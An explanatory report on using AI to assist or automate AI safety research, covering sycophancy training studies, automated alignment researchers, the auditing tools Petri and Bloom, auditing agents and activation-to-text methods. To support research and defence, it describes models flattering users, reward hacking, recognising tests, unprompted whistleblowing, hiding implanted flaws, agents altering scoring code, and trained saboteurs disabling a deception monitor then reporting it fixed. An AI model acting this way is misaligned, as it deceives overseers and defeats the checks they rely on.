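# Using AI to speed up AI safety research: automating tasks or assisting researchers

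## What safety research consists of and how AI can take part

AI safety research studies how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. This report mostly discusses alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Other parts of safety research include evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves; red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weak points; interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings; and monitoring models in use.

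Some safety research concerns products already on sale, such as chatbots that flatter people, make things up and help with harmful requests if someone phrases the request cleverly enough. Other research concerns future systems that would be far more capable than their overseers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that making such systems safe could take a huge amount of work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. This is why there is interest in getting AI to do some of the work.

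AI can assist a human researcher by helping with parts of the work while the researcher chooses the question, steers and judges the result. It can also automate a whole task, from a stated goal to a finished result, while people at most set the goal and review the output. Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between, and following one small project is the easiest way to see where.

### A small project from start to finish

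The project tests whether a certain training method makes a chatbot less sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as the tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate users.

It starts with a threat model, an account of how the behaviour could lead to harm. Cheng and colleagues provide much of this account. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In one case from the study, reported by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The top-voted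 human reply on Reddit explained that when a park has no bins, you should take your rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Next, somebody has to turn this into a question that an experiment can answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind started from the fact that a model often answers a plain question correctly but gets it wrong once the user has voiced an opinion. Since the model already has a good answer, perhaps that answer can be used to train it. In the simpler version of their method, the researchers record the model's answer to a plain question such as "What is 2+2?". They then add a line in which the user says they like a wrong option, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway.

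The sycophancy measure is based on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Irpan and colleagues inserted a user's wrong suggestion into the exam questions and counted how often the model picked it. They also ran the exam unaltered to check that reducing sycophancy hadn't made the model less capable. The measure leaves out much of the threat model, since a model could get a perfect score and still praise a user's bad work.

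The experiment compared consistency training with two alternatives on four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first alternative was training on answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model a better and a worse answer and trains it to favor the better one. Consistency training reduced sycophancy without hurting exam scores. Training on the older model's answers did worse on every model, except for a tie on sycophancy with the smallest. DPO was extremely effective on that smallest model but the least effective of the three methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

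The next step, interpreting the results, is less clear-cut. The DPO result means that a team with access only to small models could easily have recommended the wrong method. Exam scores also rose unexpectedly, though only a little, on some models, even with a variant that works on the model's internal activity and never shows it an answer. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to ignore irrelevant facts and so attended better to the relevant ones, or may just have got some practice at multiple-choice questions, but their data aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

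Last, a developer has to use the finding in a decision about a model, which can go wrong even when the relevant research exists. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good and trial users liked the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, began a full rollback within days, and later committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

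### Who chooses, who works and who checks

An AI assistant could help at any of these stages while the researcher stays in charge. People tend to limit that help in the way one later study did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked 28 experienced researchers to propose training methods against sycophancy and similar failures. The researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but they had to come up with the idea themselves.

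The same study also gave the job to agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Anthropic, where part of the team works, calls these agents automated alignment researchers. People defined the failure ("caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth") and picked the benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions used for scoring. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that it drew out the behaviour. Four agents then surveyed the literature. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score, looked at what the others had found, and tried again.

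One of these short papers, on sycophancy, proposes asking the model a question, letting it answer, and then pushing back with "Are you sure? I think it is …". The model produces one continuation that keeps its original answer and one that gives in to the pushback, and DPO trains it to prefer the first. The proposal reads like something a competent human might have suggested.

Much of the checking was automatic too. A second AI model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by training on test data. A separate program scored the methods and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the held-out test, a benchmark kept back to check that a gain is real. For sycophancy, this test involved users pushing back over several turns. Finally, the team ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke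 the behaviour and another grades the outcome. The agents' methods mostly passed these tests, and people then had to interpret the results.

| Stage | Assistance | Automation, as Chen and colleagues arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Researcher decides which harm matters; AI gathers reports of it | People choose and define the failure |
| Question | Researcher poses it; AI finds related papers | People set the goal; agents choose which methods to try |
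| Measure | Researcher designs the test; AI drafts items; researcher reads a sample | People choose the benchmarks and inspect samples |
| Experiment | Researcher designs it; AI writes code; researcher reviews the code | Agents design and run it; other programs check and score it |
| Interpretation | Researcher draws the conclusion; AI suggests objections | Agents read the scores and pick the next method; people judge what the best method is worth |
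| Decision | Developer decides | Developer decides |

A project can be automated at one stage and done entirely by people at the next. The amount of automation can also vary within a stage. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent design benchmarks under four levels of human direction. At the lowest level, the agent chose everything itself. At the second, a person wrote one sentence about what to measure. At the third, the agent received a detailed specification and a selected set of sources. At the highest, a person also looked at the results between rounds and wrote what to do next. More specific direction still produced better benchmarks.

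A further stage is what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Carlsmith distinguishes this from an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An alignment MVP might still depend on human supervision. Arguments about "automating alignment" can be confusing because people sometimes mean one and sometimes the other.

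### Running a procedure or doing the research

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI runs a procedure that people have already designed. For example, once somebody has worked out how to add a misleading suggestion to an exam question, an AI can produce thousands more such questions across every subject. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including coming up with ideas.

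Hobbhahn expects the automation of both pipelines and research to arrive gradually. Pipelines would start with simple protocols and incorporate more expert knowledge, until agents do even the narrow conceptual work while people steer and verify. In research, AI would first help with odd jobs, then handle well-scoped 30-minute projects, though its own ideas would be mostly useless at that stage. It would then move on to four-hour projects, then to projects of eight hours or more even when they are poorly scoped, and eventually to projects lasting months. Hobbhahn wanted work on automation to start immediately, and in 2025 thought that many pipelines were ready but was much more sceptical about research.

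The sycophancy agents of 2026 do not fit neatly into Hobbhahn's steps, which assume that agents will learn to handle longer projects and vaguer ones at about the same time. These agents ran for up to two days and devised their own methods, so their work counts as research automation, but people had scoped the problem very tightly. So far, agents seem to have learned to handle longer projects before vaguer ones.

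### How people judge the results

A task is much easier to hand over if you can tell whether the result is good. Carlsmith sorts research into three classes on this basis.

"Number go up" work has a clear quantitative metric, such as the rate of sycophancy, one of Carlsmith's examples. Tasks of this kind are scored tasks, meaning that a fixed measure grades the result automatically. This lets an agent hill-climb, or repeatedly change a method to raise its score. It can also lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. On the exam test above, for example, a model that contradicted every suggestion, right or wrong, would appear free of sycophancy.

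Evaluating "normal science" involves vaguer questions, such as whether the experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation of the result fits the other data, and what that interpretation predicts. The puzzle of the rising exam scores is an example. No single number resolves it, but researchers could learn something by testing the trained models on questions that are not multiple-choice. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work and puts most empirical alignment research in this class. Empirical research here means designing and running experiments, given some notion of the work's goal.

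Conceptual research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what to aim for, what could go wrong and how to measure it. Researchers have no experiment or proof to consult when they judge it, so they rely on thought and argument, and often go on disagreeing. For example, it is largely a conceptual question today whether a small model's habit of giving in to users is evidence of how a far more capable model would treat its overseers. That could change. Carlsmith points out that better models have already made some old theoretical disputes about deceptive AI testable.

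*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a second set of terms. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but many are still easy to check. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule. The fuzzy tasks that cause trouble are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A second reviewer may catch a random slip but will probably share a systematic bias.

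One of Bowkis and colleagues' main examples is deciding what a test result implies about how a model will behave in real use. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. If three sycophancy tests use the same question template, passing all three provides little more evidence than passing one. Both problems arise in what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous, based on all the evidence. In the early stage of automation they describe, agents improve scores and generate tests while people set the targets and assemble this assessment. Later, agents invent new metrics and increasingly write the assessment too, and the human researchers' role becomes more like that of a funding body reviewing the output of a grant.

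The two schemes partly overlap. Carlsmith's concerns what evidence a judge can draw on, while the one from Bowkis and colleagues concerns whether the judge gets it right. Carlsmith sees interpreting an alignment experiment as similar to ordinary science, which gives grounds for optimism. Bowkis and colleagues are more wary of it, because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to check whether the interpretation was correct.

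### From a plan to working agents

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) made training AI to do alignment research one of the three main parts of the company's work. OpenAI believed that evaluating such research is substantially easier than producing it, so human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing. It acknowledged that its models were not yet capable enough, and that any model able to help might already be too dangerous. A year later, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI gave a new team four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to solve the alignment of superintelligence. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine agents worked in parallel on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in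 for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The paper concluded that automated research was already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that designing evaluations was becoming the bottleneck. The sycophancy agents followed in August. By October, Li and colleagues at Meta had an agent designing the benchmarks as well, a task that Chen and colleagues had left to people.

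## Tools built for particular safety tasks

Chen and colleagues used Petri for a final check of their agents' methods. It is one of several tools each built for a particular task in safety research. Most of these tools run a procedure that people designed, which makes them pipeline automation in Hobbhahn's sense. A few also work out what to look for. The tools differ widely in how much a person has to write beforehand and read afterwards.

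### Auditing a model's behaviour

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate most of the work of testing how a chatbot behaves in a delicate situation. The researcher supplies a hypothesis and a scenario, and Petri builds whatever fake emails and files the scenario needs, runs the model, reads the transcripts and adds up the results. The researcher then reviews the results and revises the scenario.

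An audit starts from a seed, an instruction in plain English. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the manual for the current version, uses the example of a one-paragraph seed named "manic_episode_sycophancy", which tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. A model acting as the auditor reads the seed, invents the user and writes a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. The auditor then writes the user's messages one at a time, adapting them to the replies of the target, the model being tested. If the scenario calls for the target to read files or send emails, the auditor makes up the tools and their output. When the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The auditor has 30 turns by default.

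A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy, whether the target did anything admirable, and whether it recognised that it was in a test. The judge justifies each score in writing and cites specific messages, so a researcher can check a surprising score by reading a few lines. Running all 170 or so built-in seeds typically takes a few hours.

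In the pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic had made both the test and the winning model. In May 2026 it handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The scores are useful only for comparisons. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) points out that a model's average depends on how many of the seeds give it a chance to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary.

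Single transcripts can be more informative than the averages. In one series of audits, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, gave them a dull task such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, and some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic then reran the scenario with one thing changed at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone, and when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. With Petri, testing another variant takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

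The results are much less useful if the target recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use. Anthropic tried two remedies in January 2026. People added more concrete background to the seeds so that the auditor would invent fewer implausible details. Another model also checked each of the auditor's moves before the target saw it, and asked for a rewrite if the move looked unrealistic. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced test recognition by a median of 21.7%, the extra check by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases where the target wrote that it was in a test. The changes also made the temptations so inconspicuous that some models missed them, so their scores for drastic unrequested action fell for a reason unrelated to safety. A later add-on called Dish goes further by running the target with its real system prompt, inside the software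 people use it with, such as Claude Code.

Researchers using Petri now spend most of their time thinking up situations. At Anthropic, they brainstorm a long list, draft rough seeds and try them on a few models. They sometimes include an older model that misbehaves more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check whether a seed can provoke any misbehavior. Then they read the transcripts to see if the auditor did what they meant. Petri therefore depends on researchers' ideas about what might go wrong, and some developers are trying to automate seed writing too. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

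### Measuring one behaviour

Petri is good at finding worrying conversations, but not at establishing how common they are. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presented a companion tool for measuring this. The researcher describes one behaviour and can add example transcripts. A model expands the description to explain how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters. A model then invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt. A model acts out the scenarios with the target, playing both the user and any tools, until the target shows the behaviour or the turns run out. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a "meta-judge" writes a report on the whole set.

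Bloom's main output is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Before running Bloom at scale, the researcher generates a small sample and checks whether it captures the intended behaviour, often adjusting the settings several times. Gupta and colleagues describe this as the most hands-on part. They used Bloom to produce benchmarks for four behaviours, including sycophancy towards deluded users and a model's bias in favour of itself, and ran them on 16 models. Conceiving, refining and generating the benchmarks took a few days.

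It is hard to check such a tool, because nobody knows how often a model really misbehaves. Gupta and colleagues therefore instructed models to behave oddly in one of ten ways, hid the instructions from the models running the evaluation, and compared each odd model with an ordinary copy. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the team read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to, so there was little difference for Bloom to detect.

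The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts exactly as people did. But the team had tuned the judge's instructions partly on that model's mistakes, and there were only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours. Anyone measuring a new behaviour would do well to score some transcripts themselves.

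A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which model plays the user. One quirk was a habit of becoming more and more enthusiastic. The quirky and ordinary models' scores differed by about one point out of ten when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six when other models did. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean either that the target is well behaved or that the evaluator is bad at eliciting the behavior.

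### Agents that look for hidden flaws

Bloom needs a description of the behaviour and Petri needs a scenario, but an auditor often has neither. In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents and tested them on models that researchers had deliberately given flaws, so the right answer was known.

The investigator agent had the hardest task, a puzzle that Anthropic had previously set for human teams. Anthropic had first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, which score answers during another model's training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and never to reveal why. It left the other five out of this second stage to test whether the model had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than 47 separate habits.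 An auditor who notices chocolate in odd recipes must still find this general aim to win.

Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. In one run, the agent found signs in the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic had also used the puzzle while developing the agent.

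The evaluation agent did much the same job as Bloom. Given a description of a behaviour, it designed, coded and ran a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent received no description. It held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

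*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later gave auditing agents a harder and more varied test. It implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each, to make 56 models, all trained not to confess. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success. Even with this generous rule, an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50%.

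Those tools had another model write varied prompts for the target, some of which asked it to write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gushed over work by Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When it wrote the user's lines, it produced "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent tried such lines on the target, saw its tone change and correctly identified the behavior.

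Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Agents often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. They followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an incidental oddity. A human auditor with the same tool output might have done better, but the experiment compared agents only with other agents. The results suggest that a developer who wants to automate audits can't just give an agent the tools that look most informative.

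Other agents try to fix the flaws as well as find them. Anthropic's A3, from March 2026, retrains models to remove safety failures with minimal human help, and Anthropic's automated alignment researchers invent their own training methods.

### Turning internal activity into words

A model that has learned to hide something in conversation may still reveal it in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading words and producing them. However, people can't read these numbers.

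In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label individual neurons in the older and much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 was shown passages of text and how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and it wrote a short label for what seemed to activate the neuron. Then, given only the label and some other passages, GPT-4 predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. Labels scored higher when the predictions were closer to the neuron's real activity. Nobody had to read the labels, which mattered because the largest GPT-2 has more than 300,000 neurons. Most of the labels scored poorly, though, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features that each tend to represent one thing, and had models label those instead.

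Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together to explain activations without a fixed list of features. One receives an activation h and describes it in ordinary language. The other receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖². This resembles the test from 2023, except that the models are now trained to pass it.

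The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the pair's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Because this measure doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, the two models could in principle use a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the describing model for moving too far from that starting point.

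A researcher picks words in a transcript, reads descriptions of the activations at those words, and then has to check whether the descriptions are right. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated foreign-language answers.

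The method is also relevant to Petri's problem with targets that recognise a test. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions pointed to test recognition in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was in a test. The same measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rates are useful for comparing tests but don't show how often the model really took a scenario for a test.

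The descriptions also contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The errors are usually related to the topic, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur over several neighbouring words.

The team also had an auditing agent use the tool to investigate a version of the model that exploits reward models. Agents with the tool could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The tool did not help agents find noticeably more of the model's odd habits. When agents could search the documents that had taught the model about reward models' errors, ordinary search worked so well that the tool added nothing.

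Anthropic's activation oracles answer researchers' questions about a model's activations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had responded by moving away from its old aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given the details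 these tools invent. A false lead wastes a researcher's afternoon, but a monitor that nobody double-checks could miss a serious problem.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Automated audits produce far more text than anyone can read. Docent, made by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lets a researcher ask plain-language questions about a large set of transcripts, such as where an agent cheated. An AI model returns the matching passages, sorted into groups, and the researcher checks them against the original transcripts. The researcher still has to think of the question. Another approach, which in principle doesn't require one, is to have a model summarize every transcript and then summarize the summaries.

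*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of this second approach. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, edited it so that it no longer looked for deception, then reported it fixed. An in-house version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, along with scores and a summary report. One of the researchers then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

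The researcher classified all five models correctly. With only the report and average scores, the researcher would have identified just one of the three sabotaging models. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, and in some transcripts the models had even written outright that they intended it. But all five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved erratically in many small ways, and this obscured the important evidence when the tool combined thousands of results. The researcher found that evidence by sorting the transcripts by score and reading the highest-scoring ones. A score for "bizarre behaviour" was particularly useful.

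For this job, AI was better at choosing what a person should read than at reading it for them. The harmless models in the test behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases, and Treutlein and colleagues say the automated report would have been enough if the comparison had been with one of those. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and a model that did hide it would leave less for either the tool or the person to find.

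### Aids for researchers and their coding agents

Much of the writing on alignment is in forum posts and company blogs that ordinary academic search engines cover badly. Search tools made for the field collect this writing in one database and look for passages close in meaning to a question, even if the wording differs. A chatbot built for the website AISafety.info writes answers from such passages and links to them. Researchers still have to read the linked posts, since a chatbot can cite a real post for a claim that isn't in it.

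Proof assistants help with the mathematical side of safety research. A researcher states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof, and the program checks every step. Researchers can then safely accept a proof from an untrusted AI, but only if the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a proof that a system will never resist being switched off is only as good as its definition of "resist", which somebody has to read and think about. Most conceptual research is not precise enough to put into Lean. The alignment researcher Abram Demski has proposed tools to give researchers feedback on their thinking.

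In 2025, coding agents made small mistakes with popular software such as PyTorch, but they often misunderstood how the specialist packages used by interpretability researchers worked as a whole. One proposed remedy is to have an agent write a guide to the package. The agent reads the documentation, attempts some realistic tasks, and records what it got wrong and how it fixed it. A fresh agent then attempts the tasks with only the guide to help it, and its mistakes are added to the next version. Agents can do nearly all of this themselves, but a person chooses tasks that are worth learning.

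A researcher who knows the package might go further and spend a day building a ready-made test environment. One for sparse autoencoders could include working code for training and scoring them, so that an agent can try a new variant by changing a few lines. The researcher also lists which files the agent may edit, because agents sometimes change the scoring code without being told to. An agent may only be trying to clear an error message, but the change can make later scores far too high or too low. Both ideas exist as pilot versions, without measurements of how much they help. The same proposal recommends building benchmarks to measure this, with tasks ranging from writing a single function to replicating a whole paper.

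The table starts with the tools closest to assistance and ends with those closest to automation.

| Tool | What a person does | What the tool does | Place between assistance and automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Asks the question, reads the sources | Finds passages, drafts an answer | Assistance |
| Proof assistant with AI | Writes or checks the formal statement | Writes the proof and checks every step | Assistance with the research; automation of the proof |
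| Docent | Asks the question, checks the passages | Searches and groups transcripts | Assistance |
| Activation-to-text tools | Choose where to look, test the explanation | Describe internal activity | Assistance, or one instrument among several for an auditing agent |
| Package guides and test environments | Choose tasks, set limits on what agents may edit | Help an agent write and run experiments | Either, depending on who directs the agent |
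| Automated feature labelling | Designs the loop | Labels each neuron or feature and scores the label | Pipeline automation |
| Petri | Writes seeds, reads the worst transcripts | Stages conversations and scores them | Pipeline automation |
| Bloom | Defines the behaviour, checks a sample | Invents scenarios, runs them and computes a rate | Pipeline automation |
| Auditing agents | Supply the model and tools, review the findings | Form and test hypotheses about hidden flaws | Close to research automation, on a narrow task |

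## The case for handing whole tasks to AI now

Most of these tools still need a person to decide what to look for and to read the worst results. Some researchers want AI to take over much more of the work, and want people to start preparing for this before AI can do all of it. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Hobbhahn wrote in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that using AI for safety work "should be a priority today already".

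### Why not wait for better models

The argument starts with how few people do safety work. According to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on the news site Transformer, about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced the first GPT model, and about 600 were by 2025. Far more people do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, and AI companies are going to automate that work. If safety research still depends on the pace of a few hundred people, it will fall further behind. Hobbhahn also thinks people will struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI's help. On this view, someone will eventually have to automate some safety work, and the only open question is when to start.

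One reason to start early is that models become good at different jobs at different times. Hobbhahn expects AI to take over a lot of the technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help much with threat models. A developer who waits for an AI that can do everything loses the work that earlier models could have done. The next model will also be less safe than it could have been, because nobody did that work in time to apply it. Hobbhahn wants "AI system N to help increase the safety of AI system N+1".

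This only works if the preparations are finished before the model is released. If a new model comes out every six months and a team takes six months to build evaluation software around each one, the software will be ready just as that model is replaced. Hobbhahn would like safety pipelines to work more like the coding tool Cursor, which improves on the day a new model comes out.

Some jobs will stay slow however good the models get. Improving a building's physical security or changing a company's culture can take months or years. A safety method that needs a lot of computing power also needs managers' approval, at a time when everyone else in the company wants the same chips. Hobbhahn thinks a period of between three months and three years might largely determine whether AI turns out to be the best or the worst technology people have ever built. It would be better to start these slow jobs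 before that period begins.

The order of the work matters too. A model can spoil an evaluation by recognizing that it is being tested, so Hobbhahn would first develop ways to measure and reduce that recognition. Anthropic didn't make Petri's scenarios more realistic until three months after releasing the tool, so good scores from the first version are harder to trust.

Some early work will go to waste. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as the top safety researchers to make almost all of it obsolete, but thinks a head start of a few months or years is worth having. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, warns that people could waste time automating something that would have been far easier to automate with a slightly better model. How much this waste matters probably depends on what people build. Petri has been useful since its release, even if something later replaces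 it. Elaborate software that makes up for a weakness of today's models may be useless by the time it is finished.

### Why not ask an AI to "solve alignment"

Hobbhahn doesn't want developers to build an AI that can replace a top researcher and then tell it to "solve alignment". They would have no good reason to trust it. If its goals differed from theirs, they could permanently give it a great deal of power.

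The instruction is also too vague. An AI could learn much more about what people want from an instruction like "Find a training method that stops models from agreeing with users' false beliefs, without lowering exam scores." An AI this capable might also produce a plan too complicated for people to judge, unless they had already thought hard about how to evaluate one.

Hobbhahn favors running thousands of copies of an AI that is about as productive as one top researcher. Hobbhahn hopes people would be able to monitor and control each copy, because no copy would be much more capable than a person. The speed would come from the number of copies.

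### From simple procedures to months of research

Hobbhahn expects pipeline automation to go through five stages. For tests of sycophancy, they might look like this:

1. AI carries out a simple procedure, such as adding a wrong suggestion to thousands of exam questions. Researchers showed in 2022 that models could write large sets of simple test questions, and by 2025 this was normal practice.
2. The procedure becomes more sophisticated. AI now builds a whole situation, with made-up emails and files.
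3. People add more expert knowledge, for example by showing the AI good existing tests or training it on them.
4. Agents build large parts of new tests themselves and keep improving them day and night. People still do most of the conceptual work, including deciding which harms to test for.
5. Agents do most of the narrow conceptual work as well, while people steer and check the results.

Hobbhahn thinks building evaluations is a much narrower skill than AI research in general. Specialised agents might therefore maintain millions of good tests at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research. This had partly happened by late 2026, when Bloom and the agent that Li and colleagues tested could design tests from short descriptions.

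Hobbhahn's steps in research automation also differ in how much the AI decides for itself:

| Project | How well people must define it | Decisions the AI makes | The AI's new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic help, such as extending a list of examples | Completely | Hardly any | None that are good |
| 30 minutes | Well | Some | Mostly useless |
| 4 hours | Well | Some | Hit-and-miss |
| 8 hours or more | Loosely will do | Some | Pretty useful |
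| Months | Loosely will do | Almost all | As good as a top researcher's |

In interpretability, an early project might be to test several versions of one mathematical function inside a sparse autoencoder to find the best. A harder project would be to invent a better way of labelling features and compare it rigorously with the old way. Hobbhahn expects entirely new approaches to be very hard to automate, partly because researchers have spent years trying to agree on how to judge them.

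### What to prepare

Once agents carry out the projects, researchers will spend their time choosing projects and judging the results. They may have thousands of proposals and little time for each, so they will have to rely on scores. Flaws in the scoring will then matter much more. Suppose one proposal in a hundred gets a perfect score by exploiting such a flaw. A team with ten proposals will probably have none of these, but a team with a thousand will find about ten at the top of its list.

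Hobbhahn therefore wants many measures that are hard to game, and people who work out how an AI might be cheating, whether deliberately or not. One reader of the post suggested keeping part of each test private and paying anyone who finds a way to raise the score without making a model safer.

Researchers should also write descriptions of projects for agents to carry out later. In fields where Hobbhahn expects automation to have a strong effect, it might make sense for them to spend a meaningful part of their time on this instead of doing the projects themselves. The approach suits research that many agents can do at once, such as trying 50 variants of a training method. It works less well when each experiment depends on the previous one's result.

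A good task description specifies exactly what counts as success, but probably shouldn't specify how to achieve it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents did better with vague starting directions than with detailed ideas that Claude had written beforehand.

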